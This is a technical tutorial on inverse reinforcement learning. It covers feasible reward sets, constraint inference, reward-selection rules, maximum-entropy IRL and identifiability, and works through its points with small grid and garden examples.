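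So far, the observer has known where every action leads. Often, though, the observer has to learn the transition probabilities from a fixed set of recordings, which is called the offline setting. However many recordings there are, they contain no information about where an untried action leads.

Suppose a path leads away from the sunny bench, and the observer has never seen anyone take it. Staying in the sun earns a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 5, and staying in the shade earns 0. We can test three possible rewards for taking the path.

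| Reward for taking the path | Return if it leads back to the sun | Return if it leads to the shade for good | Does the reward fit the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Yes, wherever the path leads |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Possibly |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | No, wherever the path leads |

Lazzati and colleagues define two sets for this situation. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit under all transition probabilities consistent with the recordings, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit under at least one. The true feasible reward set lies between the two, and they prove that these are the tightest inner and outer limits that can be learned from the data.

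Estimates of the inner and outer sets will contain errors when recordings are limited. PIRLO, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues, allows for this by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one, so that the true set of feasible rewards lies between them with high probability. A user can then check whether a reward from another method is almost certainly feasible, almost certainly not, or impossible to judge from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of highway driving.

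They also prove that when the recordings come only from a deterministic expert, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, and then only a lower immediate reward could make it worse. In the garden, the observer cannot be certain that a reward function fits if it gives more than 1 for taking the path.

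As a result, the observer can never be certain that the expert gave up an immediate gain for a later one. Lazzati and colleagues note that this makes IRL more like copying the expert's actions.

If recordings of someone who took the path show that it leads to the shade, rewards of up to 1.8 for taking it are also certain to fit. In the worst remaining case, the visitor can go back to the sun at the next step. Taking the path for a reward of 1.8 then gives a return of 1.8 + 0.64 × 5 = 5, the same as staying.

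### Forbidden or merely costly

We have assumed that the expert was free to enter the avoided state. If a rule forbids it, avoidance doesn't even put an upper limit on the state's reward. For example, someone who walks round a garden because it is private may still love gardens. Physical limits have the same effect. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine isn't powerful enough.

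A forbidden state and one with a large enough penalty lead to the same behaviour until the alternatives get worse. The table uses the undiscounted grid again, where each white step has a penalty of 1.

| Extra steps to go round | Grey costs 4 | Grey costs 1,000 | Grey is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go round | Go round | Go round |
| 4 | Cross | Go round | Go round |
| 2,000 | Cross | Cross | Go round |
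| No way round | Cross | Cross | Never finish |

An observer who sees only the first row can't tell the three experts apart. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring constraints therefore usually assume that the observer already knows the reward.

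Scobee and Sastry's method is an early example. They assume that, without constraints, people choose each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a proposed constraint rules out routes with a total probability of p, each remaining route becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The joint probability of N recorded routes that all obey the constraint therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. The best constraint rules out the largest total probability without ruling out any route that people took.

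Avoiding a cell is weak evidence that it is forbidden if the expert had little reason to go there, as with distant cells. Suppose the expert would cross a cell on half of all routes if it were allowed. Ten routes that all avoid the cell are then 1,024 times as likely if it is forbidden as if it is allowed. If the expert would cross it on only 1% of routes, the same ten routes are only 11% more likely if it is forbidden.

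Without a limit, this method would forbid everything that nobody did in the recordings. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stopping when another would barely improve the match with the recordings.

One test of the method used a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated routes from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The method found constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading right would almost never do anyway. Another test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, after the reward had been learned from walks without it. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

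Demonstrations of several tasks provide better evidence, because a cell that is out of the way for one task may be on the best route for another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) takes this approach.

Many later methods repeatedly solve a constrained planning problem while searching for the constraints. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) reduces the task to ordinary reward inference. Its method matched or outperformed earlier ones on benchmarks with continuous movements. Hugessen's post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* explains that constraint inference and reward inference are equivalent for a broad class of constraints.

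But a penalty that reproduces the expert's behaviour in one situation may fail in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions worth 0 and 2. A softly optimal expert would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer that the actions differ by only 1.10. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that they differ by at least 1.10, because any larger difference would also result in 75%.

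A penalty of 0.90 on the better action has the same effect as the rule when that action's reward is 2. If the reward rises to 3, the expert still chooses the action 75% of the time under the rule, but 89% of the time under the same penalty. The penalty that matches a rule therefore depends on everything else in the problem.

The paper also tests this on a 36-cell grid where the expert may spend at most 2% of discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The observer infers a reward either with or without accounting for the restrictions. The table shows how much an agent loses per step by using the inferred reward instead of the true one. The losses include the softly optimal model's bonus for varied actions.

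| Cells that can have a reward | Observer accounts for restrictions | Loss with restrictions in force | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 border cells | Yes | Less than 0.0001 | Less than 0.0001 |
| All 36 | Yes | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| The 20 border cells | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 | No | 0.010 | 0.59 |

An observer who ignores the restrictions can imitate them with penalties more easily when all 36 cells can have rewards. This reduces the loss while the restrictions are in force, but doubles it once they are removed.

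Inferring a constraint instead of a penalty doesn't guarantee that the result will carry over either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the learned constraint is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure, which control theory calls a backward reachable tube. A careful driver stays away from a cliff edge and also never approaches it too fast to stop. Neither the edge nor such an approach appears in the recordings, so the observer can't distinguish the edge from the speeds that would make going over it inevitable. Scobee and Sastry's method extends the constraint in the same way when each action has only one possible outcome. It forbids any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until there is nothing more to forbid. The resulting constraint depends on the car's brakes as well as on the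 cliff, so it may be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse brakes.

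## Rules that pick one reward from the feasible set

Many IRL algorithms return a single reward. If the expert is strictly optimal, every reward in the interior of the feasible set predicts the same behaviour, so the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of them. An algorithm that picks one relies on a further assumption, for example that simple rewards are more likely.

### The largest gap to the next-best action

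The oldest rule comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the rule out as follows:

maximise Σ over states of [ gap between the expert's action and the next-best action ] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

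where R must be feasible and each R(s) must lie between −R_max and R_max. The gap is the smallest entry of (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R for that state over the rejected actions a. The bound R_max is needed because doubling a reward doubles every gap. It affects only the scale of the answer. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. With one extra variable per state, the problem becomes a linear programme.

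In the walk home example, only the junction offers a choice, so there is a single gap, 1.25 R(park) − R(road) − 0.25 R(home). With R_max = 1, the penalty sets a state's reward to 0 unless the absolute value of its coefficient exceeds λ, in which case the reward is 1 or −1.

| Penalty λ | Park | Road | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
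| Above 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walker's true reward for being home was 1, but with a small penalty the programme assigns home a negative reward. The road leads home sooner than the park does, so a negative reward for home makes the choice of the park look more decisive. A larger penalty removes this mistake, but only by setting the reward for home to zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical penalty, and that the zero reward is a solution when the penalty is at or above it. In the walk, the critical penalty is 1.25, the largest coefficient. They suggest searching for a penalty just below the critical value to get the simplest nonzero reward, which for the walker would reward only the park.

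Ng and Russell tested their programme on a 5×5 grid, which Shaz-5 describes in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. According to The Gradient, only one state has a reward in the true reward function, and the recovered reward became simpler as Ng and Russell raised λ. In Shaz-5's reimplementation, the recovered reward closely matched the true one.

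Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16×16 grid with 10% random moves, λ = 2 and R_max = 100. The test was favourable because the penalty favours rewards for which few states matter, and in this grid only one did. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward would score about 0. The best actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward, the disagreements in the other 6% should be ties under that reward, apart from numerical error.

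Ties are a weakness of this rule, because it maximises the sum of the gaps and so can shrink one gap to enlarge the others. In the six-cell grid, the weights must satisfy w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. If we limit both weights to the range from −1 to 1 and set λ = 0, the best w₁ is −1. Lowering w₀ makes white cells worse, which widens the gaps in four cells by a total of 4.149 per unit. Once w₀ falls below −0.313, lowering it further also narrows the gap in the top right corner, by 2.539 per unit. The sum still grows, so the rule picks the weights (−0.39, −1), where the top right gap is zero and the best actions tie.

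These weights are on the edge of the cone, so they make the detour, the most informative choice in the grid, a tie. Penalising the size of the weights doesn't help, because the solution stays on this edge until λ reaches 1.17 and then jumps to zero.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng also search for weights that separate the expert from other policies, but they use the weights only to find a good policy. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, which begins with an arbitrary one, and repeats three steps:

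1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.

When the algorithm stops, no weights of length at most 1 make the expert more than ε better than every policy on the list. The user can inspect the policies and choose one, or have the agent pick one at random at the start of each run. With the right probabilities, the agent's average feature counts are within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows as k/((1−γ)²ε²) for k features, up to a logarithmic factor. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

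They also give a simpler version that replaces the first step with a projection. It takes the line joining the previous projected point to the newest policy's feature counts, and finds the point on that line nearest to the expert's counts. The new weights point from there to the expert's counts. We can run this version by hand on the six-cell grid, starting every walk in the top right corner. The expert's counts for white and grey are (4.10, 0).

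Suppose the first policy on the list crosses the grey cell, with counts of (1.81, 0.9). Subtracting these from the expert's counts gives the first weights, (2.29, −0.9), which reward white cells and so lie outside the cone. An agent with these weights stays on white forever, with counts of (10, 0). The next weights are perpendicular to the line between (1.81, 0.9) and (10, 0), so w₁ is 8.19/0.9 = 9.1 times w₀, and both are negative. These weights lie inside the cone, so their optimal policy is the expert's and the algorithm stops.

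If the algorithm had started from the policy of staying on white forever, it would have needed four sets of weights, and the last set would have had a ratio of 4.2. Both runs recover the expert's policy exactly, but one makes grey look more than twice as bad as the other, only because they started from different policies.

### Letting a prior decide

Bayesian IRL states its assumption openly. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and update it on the expert's actions. If the expert is strictly optimal, every reward in the interior of the feasible set predicts those actions with certainty. Updating therefore removes the rewards outside the set and leaves the relative probabilities inside it unchanged. Once the observer knows the policy, watching it again has no effect. (A softly optimal expert's choices can shift the probabilities within the set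 as well.)

To act, an agent can choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that this is the same as planning with the average reward. If d is a policy's occupancy measure, its return under reward r is proportional to r·d, so

average loss = average over r of [ best return under r − r·d ] = constant − r̄·d,

where r̄ is the average reward. The best return under each r doesn't depend on which policy the agent picks, so minimising the loss means maximising r̄·d.

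The average depends on the prior, and a neutral prior is hard to find. Under a flat prior over all rewards, the feasible set has no average because it is unbounded. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a flat prior on a box, which makes all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 equally likely. But under this prior, some policies are more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. In the garden, with rewards that depend only on the bench, always seeking the sun and always seeking the shade each have probability 1/2. Always staying on the current bench has probability zero, because it requires the two rewards to be exactly equal.

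Lazzati and Metelli prove that the box can also make some policies more likely than others when rewards depend on actions. To correct this, they bound the value function V and the advantages A instead of the reward. Every feasible reward has the form V − γPV + A, and converting a region of (V, A) pairs into rewards multiplies its volume by the determinant of I − γP_π, which differs between policies. They scale the bound on V for each policy to cancel this factor, so every deterministic policy is equally likely under the new prior.

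The average reward then has a simple formula. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The penalty on each rejected action is uniform between zero and the limit, so all these penalties have the same average. After rescaling, the average reward, which they call the centroid, is:

- 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits
- 0 for every other action in those states
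- 1/|A| for every action in a state the expert never visits.

The formula doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so recordings of the expert are enough to compute the centroid. Suppose the expert visits 20 states, and the least common one appears in 10% of recordings. If each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states, their bound guarantees that about 60 recordings give the exact centroid with 95% probability.

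The result is a reward for doing what the expert did. In the garden, it gives 1 for moving from the shade to the sun, 1 for staying in the sun, and 0 for the other two actions. This is the reward of the visitor who doesn't care about sun and only dislikes those two actions. An agent with this reward is equally well off on either bench, so it wouldn't give up anything to start in the sun.

Lazzati and Metelli observed similar behaviour in a 10×10 grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. When they reversed the effects of the arrow actions and planned with the centroid in the changed grid, the policy replayed the expert's actions as far as possible. That is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert wanted to reach the cell where it stopped.

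### Maximising the gap to a bad policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes a rule for users who know of a policy that is much worse than the demonstrators. It picks the feasible reward that maximises

r·(d̄_E − d_base),

where d̄_E is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and d_base is that of the bad policy. For a language model, the bad policy could be the model before fine-tuning. If there is no natural candidate, the paper suggests a policy that acts at random.

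The rule picks a reward under which the demonstrators and the bad policy do equally well only if they do equally well under every feasible reward. But its objective is linear, so its maximum is at a corner of the feasible set, and which corner depends on the bad policy. We can test this in the six-cell grid, again starting in the top right cell and limiting the weights to the box.

| Bad policy | Weights selected | Meaning |
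|---|---|---|
| Cross the grey cell | (0, −1) | White cells cost nothing, so there is no reason to finish |
| Stay on white for ever | (−0.39, −1) | The detour and the grey cell tie |
| Move at random | (−0.39, −1) | The detour and the grey cell tie |

The paper proposes requiring every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by some positive amount. This moves the chosen reward away from the edges of the feasible set.

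Its main experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The experiment measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, which treats demonstrators as softly optimal, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. This is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for the selection rule, because the maximum-entropy method also lacked the feasible set's constraints.

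### Different rules on the same cone

The six-cell grid is simple enough to compare several rules exactly. We again keep both weights between −1 and 1, which reduces the cone to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1).

**Largest smallest margin.** Instead of adding up the gaps, we can make the smallest one as large as possible. The two conditions that define the cone have margins of −w₀ and 2.539w₀ − w₁. Both are largest when w₁ = −1, and the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

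−w₀ = 2.539w₀ + 1, so w₀ = −1/3.539 = −0.283.

The ratio w₁/w₀ is 3.54.

**Mean of a flat prior on the box.** The mean of a triangle is the average of its corners, here (−0.131, −0.667). The ratio is 5.08, exactly twice the minimum of 2.539.

**Bisecting direction.** The cone's edges point along (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539). Dividing the second vector by its length, 2.729, gives the unit vector (−0.366, −0.930). Adding the two unit vectors gives the bisecting direction, (−0.366, −1.930). The ratio of its second component to its first is 5.27.

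| Rule | Ratio w₁/w₀ |
|---|---|
| Largest sum of gaps | 2.54 |
| Largest smallest margin | 3.54 |
| Mean of a flat prior on the box | 5.08 |
| Bisecting direction | 5.27 |

Small changes to a rule also change its answer. The margin rule gives 3.54 if we use the two conditions as written, but 3.20 if we use the value differences for all fifteen comparisons in the grid. If we scale each condition's coefficients to length one, the margins become distances to the cone's edges, so the rule picks the bisector, which is equally far from both, and gives 5.27. The mean also depends on the shape of the prior. It is 5.27 for a flat prior on a disc and 6.08 for a flat prior on the diamond |w₀| + |w₁| ≤ 1.

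In the original grid, all these weights except those on the edge lead to the expert's policy. The differences matter when the grid changes. Suppose the detour takes four extra steps instead of two. Going round is then best only if grey is at least

1 + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ = 3.79

times as bad as white. An agent that uses the margin rule, with a ratio of 3.54, crosses the grey cell. An agent that uses the flat prior or the bisector goes round. If the true weights are (−1, −3), going round loses 0.71. If they are (−1, −10), crossing loses 5.59. The expert's behaviour in the original grid fits both.

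A cautious agent might minimise its largest possible loss over the triangle instead of choosing a reward. In the changed grid, crossing can lose up to 0.90, when white cells carry no penalty, and going round can lose up to 0.44, at the other edge. The agent does best by crossing about one time in three, which limits its expected loss to 0.30. Lazzati and Metelli argue that such worst-case methods may be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. They point out that the result also depends on the box, without which the possible loss would be infinite.

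### How to read the selected reward

The main argument for selection rules is that a planner needs a reward, and in the original environment any reward in the interior of the feasible set will do. Sometimes the user also has good grounds for the assumption the rule adds, for example if only one place in a maze contains food. A clearly stated rule is also better than leaving the choice to a solver's tie-breaking.

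Zhu and colleagues also argue for convex formulations like Ng and Russell's on grounds of reproducibility. Most IRL methods search for a local optimum and may not converge, whereas the optimal value of a convex problem doesn't depend on where the search starts. They think reproducibility matters especially in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers use IRL to estimate the rewards behind animal or human behaviour and base later experiments on those estimates.

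But a reproducible answer can still be wrong. Two laboratories that apply the small-penalty rule to the walk home will agree that the walker hates being home. The problem is most serious in the applications Zhu and colleagues have in mind, where the reward is the finding and not just a means to a policy. From the six-cell grid, a researcher can report that the expert finds grey at least 2.539 times as bad as white, since this holds throughout the cone. A figure of 5.1 depends on the prior, so it shouldn't be read as the expert's reward.

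### Grading rewards instead of choosing one

*Reward Compatibility* takes a different approach. The user proposes a reward, and the algorithm measures how well it fits the expert's behaviour. The measure is the expert's shortfall under that reward:

shortfall(r) = best possible return under r − expert's return under r.

A reward is in the feasible set exactly when its shortfall is zero. In the paper's example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Neither is feasible, but the first has a shortfall of only 0.01, while the second has a shortfall of 1. The algorithm accepts rewards whose shortfall is at most Δ, a threshold the user sets.

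In the six-cell grid, weights of (−1, −2) have a shortfall of 4.10 − 3.61 = 0.49 from the top right corner. Weights of (1, 0), under which the expert should never have finished, have a shortfall of 5.90. A yes-or-no test rejects both without showing that the first is much closer to passing.

The paper argues that this measure can scale to large state spaces, whereas learning the feasible set can't. The proof of the second claim uses a one-step task with S possible starting states and two actions in each. A single feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Any non-negative weight on this feature fits an expert who always takes the first action, but only a weight of zero fits if the expert takes the second action in just one state. An observer who hasn't checked every state can't tell which set is correct, so learning the feasible set takes at least S observations of the expert's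 choices, even when transitions and rewards are linear in known features.

The shortfall is much less sensitive to a single state. If all starting states are equally likely and the expert takes the second action in one of them, a weight of 1 has a shortfall of 1/S. With a million states, an observer who missed the exception would misjudge the shortfall by one millionth.

To estimate the shortfall, the algorithm needs only two numbers for each proposed reward. The expert's return is the average over the recordings. For the best possible return, the algorithm first explores the environment without a reward, and collects enough data to plan well for any reward the user might propose later. When transitions and rewards are linear in d features and tasks last H steps, the number of exploratory runs needed for an accuracy of ε grows roughly as

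H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of states doesn't appear. In exchange, the algorithm may misjudge rewards whose shortfall is within ε of the threshold.

A reward with a small shortfall can still be unsafe to use. An agent that plans with the first muffin reward will eat the cake, which the expert may detest. The shortfall measures how well the expert does under the proposed reward, whereas policy loss measures how well the agent does under the true one. The shortfall also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the weights (1, 0) by 100 reduces their shortfall from 5.90 to 0.06 without changing which behaviour is optimal, and the zero reward always has a shortfall of zero. A threshold on the shortfall is therefore informative only if the user fixes the scale of the rewards first, and even then it can't rule out degenerate rewards such as a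 constant in a task of fixed length.

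## Experts who choose better actions more often

When a perfect expert avoids an action, the observer can't tell how much worse that action is. Selection rules fill this gap with assumptions about the reward. Another approach is to assume that the expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The frequency of a mistake then indicates how much worse the action is.

The standard model of a softly optimal expert gives each action the probability

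π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summing over all actions b,

where λ is now the scale of the noise in the expert's choices. The expert becomes perfect as λ approaches zero and chooses at random as λ grows. The same formula describes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice, −Σ π log π, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For this reason, methods based on it are called maximum-entropy IRL. The values satisfy a soft version of the Bellman equation:

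Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

### From inequalities to equations

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The frequencies therefore measure differences in action value. The walker whose action values are 3.2 for the park and 2.8 for the road would take the park on 60% of days if λ = 1.

Suppose we see a walker take the park on 90% of days. With λ = 1, the gap between the two action values is log 9 = 2.20, so

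R(park) − 0.8R(road) − 0.2R(home) = 2.20.

If a perfect walker always takes the park route, we know only that the left side is at least zero, so it could be 0.01 or 1,000.

A softly optimal walker never has a true 100/0 split, but a short record can show one if the gap is large enough. If the walker takes the park on 90 days out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. If the walker takes it on all 100 days, the gap is probably above 3.5, but the record gives no upper limit. We therefore need more data from a better expert to measure how much worse a mistake is.

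### What one environment leaves open

The probability formula can be written as λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Every reward that fits the expert's policy must have this form. Conversely, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that putting any function V into this formula gives a reward under which the observed policy is softly optimal.

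To check this, choose any V and define r by the formula. Then r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

λ log Σ exp(log π(b|s) + V(s)/λ) = V(s) + λ log Σ π(b|s) = V(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the equation. No other function does, because if two solutions differed by at most D in any state, the equation would make them differ by at most γD, so D must be zero. V is therefore the expert's soft value function, and the resulting probabilities are the observed ones.

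For a perfect expert, we wrote every feasible reward as V − γE[V(s′)] plus an advantage A, and knew little more about A than its sign. Here A is λ log π, which we can observe, so the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting |S||A| unknown rewards and |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves |S| free numbers, one value of V per state.

The remaining freedom in the reward still matters, because rewards that produce the same behaviour now can lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. Suppose a softly optimal garden visitor moves from the shade to the sun 75% of the time and, once in the sun, stays there 90% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.8. All three rewards below produce exactly these probabilities. The last column shows how often a visitor in the shade would move to the sun if the garden were about to close and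 only one choice remained.

| Reward | Move to sun | Stay in shade | Stay in sun | Return to shade | Moves at closing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: sun 1.69, moving −0.55 | −0.55 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 37% |
| V set to zero everywhere | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 75% |
| Staying put assumed to earn 0 | 6.22 | 0 | 0 | −7.32 | 99.8% |

With V set to zero, the reward is log π. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. This reward also predicts that the visitor will behave the same way at closing time, when the true visitor would usually no longer bother to move.

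The difference in return between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that log π, used as the reward, gives this difference in units of λ. For example, starting in the shade, always seeking the sun is worth 6.22 more than never leaving the shade under all three rewards in the table. This holds only for the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

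### The same result in economics

Economists had this result almost twenty years earlier. In dynamic discrete choice models, each action's reward has a random component that the person can see and the observer can't. For example, the walker might want to pass a shop on the main road on some days. If these components are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the choice probabilities are the ones above.

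In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models give the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that two rewards with the same choice probabilities can differ only by shaping. Kang also describes a gradient-based estimator for both fields, from a 2025 paper with Yoganarasimhan and colleagues.

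In the economists' model, the walker takes the road on days when it is better for them, so those choices aren't mistakes. In the entropy model, the walker gives up some reward for variety by taking the road. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their choices. We can't tell from the recordings which model is right, but the answer affects whether the walker would benefit from an assistant that always sent them through the park.

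Economists usually remove the shaping freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the formula for r becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γE[V(s′)|s,a₀] − λ log π(a₀|s).

This linear system has one solution, which then gives every other reward. Van der Laan and colleagues extend the method to cases where the observer knows only an average reward over several actions in each state.

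The choice of anchor affects the conclusions, although Kang calls it a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which policies the model can fit. The bottom row of the table uses "stay put" as the anchor on both benches. This anchor is wrong, since the true reward for staying in the sun is 1.69, and it makes the visitor appear to love moving into the sun and hate moving back. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict behaviour after a change.

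### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is the same for every action in a state, it cancels when we compare two actions:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b]).

We can then calculate the differences in value between possible next states directly from the probabilities. The probabilities can also show that the assumption is wrong. If it held in the garden, the gap would be 0.8 × (V(sun) − V(shade)) from both benches. The visitor's gaps are log 3 = 1.10 in the shade and log 9 = 2.20 in the sun, so no reward that depends only on the bench can explain them. If the visitor had chosen the sun 90% of the time from both benches, we could conclude that the reward per step is 2.75 higher in the sun than in the shade.

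When such a reward exists, Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover it up to a constant exactly when every function V that makes all the action comparisons zero is constant. For deterministic moves, call two states linked if there is some state from which the expert can reach either one in a single step. The observer can then recover the reward if a chain of links connects every pair of states. With random moves, the same test works if the actions at each state have as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states.

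A knight on a chessboard fails this test. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins a black square to a white one. With γ = 0.8, we can add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1.25 from every white one. Starting from a black square, the first two changes to the discounted return are +1 and −1.25 × 0.8 = −1, which cancel, as does each later pair. The total change in return depends only on the colour of the starting square, so the knight's choices stay the same.

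The walk home fails too, because its single choice gives one equation for four unknown rewards.

Adversarial IRL, a 2017 method by Fu, Luo and Levine, is meant to separate the reward from the shaping term automatically. It trains a classifier, built from a reward term plus a shaping term, to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's. Kang shows that with deterministic moves, even perfect training recovers only log π. Recovering the reward from log π requires that the reward depend only on the state and that links connect all the states. These are the same conditions needed to calculate the reward directly from the choice probabilities.

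### Deadlines

Rewards that depend on the action can also be recoverable if the task has a deadline. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for deterministic environments where the reward doesn't change over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The observer has to know the reward for the final state and see how the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. The policy changes because earlier choices depend on future rewards as well as immediate ones, while the last choice depends only on immediate rewards.

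Suppose the garden visitor starts in the shade and makes two choices before closing time, after which nothing more is earned. There are three probabilities to observe:

| Choice | Probability | Gap in action value |
|---|---|---|
| Last choice, in the shade: move to the sun | 37% | −0.55 |
| Last choice, in the sun: stay | 63% | 0.55 |
| First choice, in the shade: move to the sun | 69% | 0.81 |

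The last choices show how the two rewards on each bench compare, but only the first choice shows how the benches compare with each other. Starting the last step in the sun must be worth (0.81 + 0.55)/0.8 = 1.69 more than starting it in the shade. We now have three equations for four rewards, which determine the rewards up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect behaviour because every visit has the same length.

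For this to work, the expert must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps. The knight fails this condition again, since after any given number of moves it can only be on squares of one colour. The paths to those states must also differ enough in how long the expert spends in each state.

### Linear features

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can remove the shaping freedom even when the task has no deadline. A perfect expert's behaviour would still be consistent with a cone of possible weights. With a softly optimal expert, shaping is the only freedom, so once it is removed the observer can recover the weights exactly.

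A rank calculation can test whether the observer can recover the weights. One matrix holds the k features of every state-action pair, and another holds the shaping term for each state, with one row per pair in both. The observer can recover the weights if and only if the matrix formed by placing these two side by side has rank k + |S|, because then no non-zero weighted sum of features is a shaping term. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab et al., 2024) uses linear algebra to characterise identifiability for tasks with a deadline, including rewards built from features.

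The garden passes the test with features for sun and moving. Let D = V(sun) − V(shade). The choices on the two benches give

w(moving) + 0.8D = log 3 = 1.10

−w(moving) + 0.8D = log 9 = 2.20.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving gives w(moving) = −0.55, and adding them gives D = 2.06. The rewards for staying put then give the weight on sun:

w(sun) = log 0.90 + 0.2V(sun)

0 = log 0.25 + 0.2V(shade).

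The difference between these is w(sun) = log(0.90/0.25) + 0.2 × 2.06 = 1.69. The visitor's weight on moving is −0.32 for each unit of sun. Observing a perfect visitor who always seeks the sun showed only that this number was between −4 and 4/9.

In practice, the observer estimates the weights from recordings. One common method finds the weights under which a softly optimal agent would have the same feature counts as the expert. Unlike in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, matching the counts determines the weights, except for changes to them that don't affect behaviour.

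Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe these directions using the curvature of the function that this method minimises. The curvature matrix for tasks with a deadline is

H = E[ZZᵀ]/λ,

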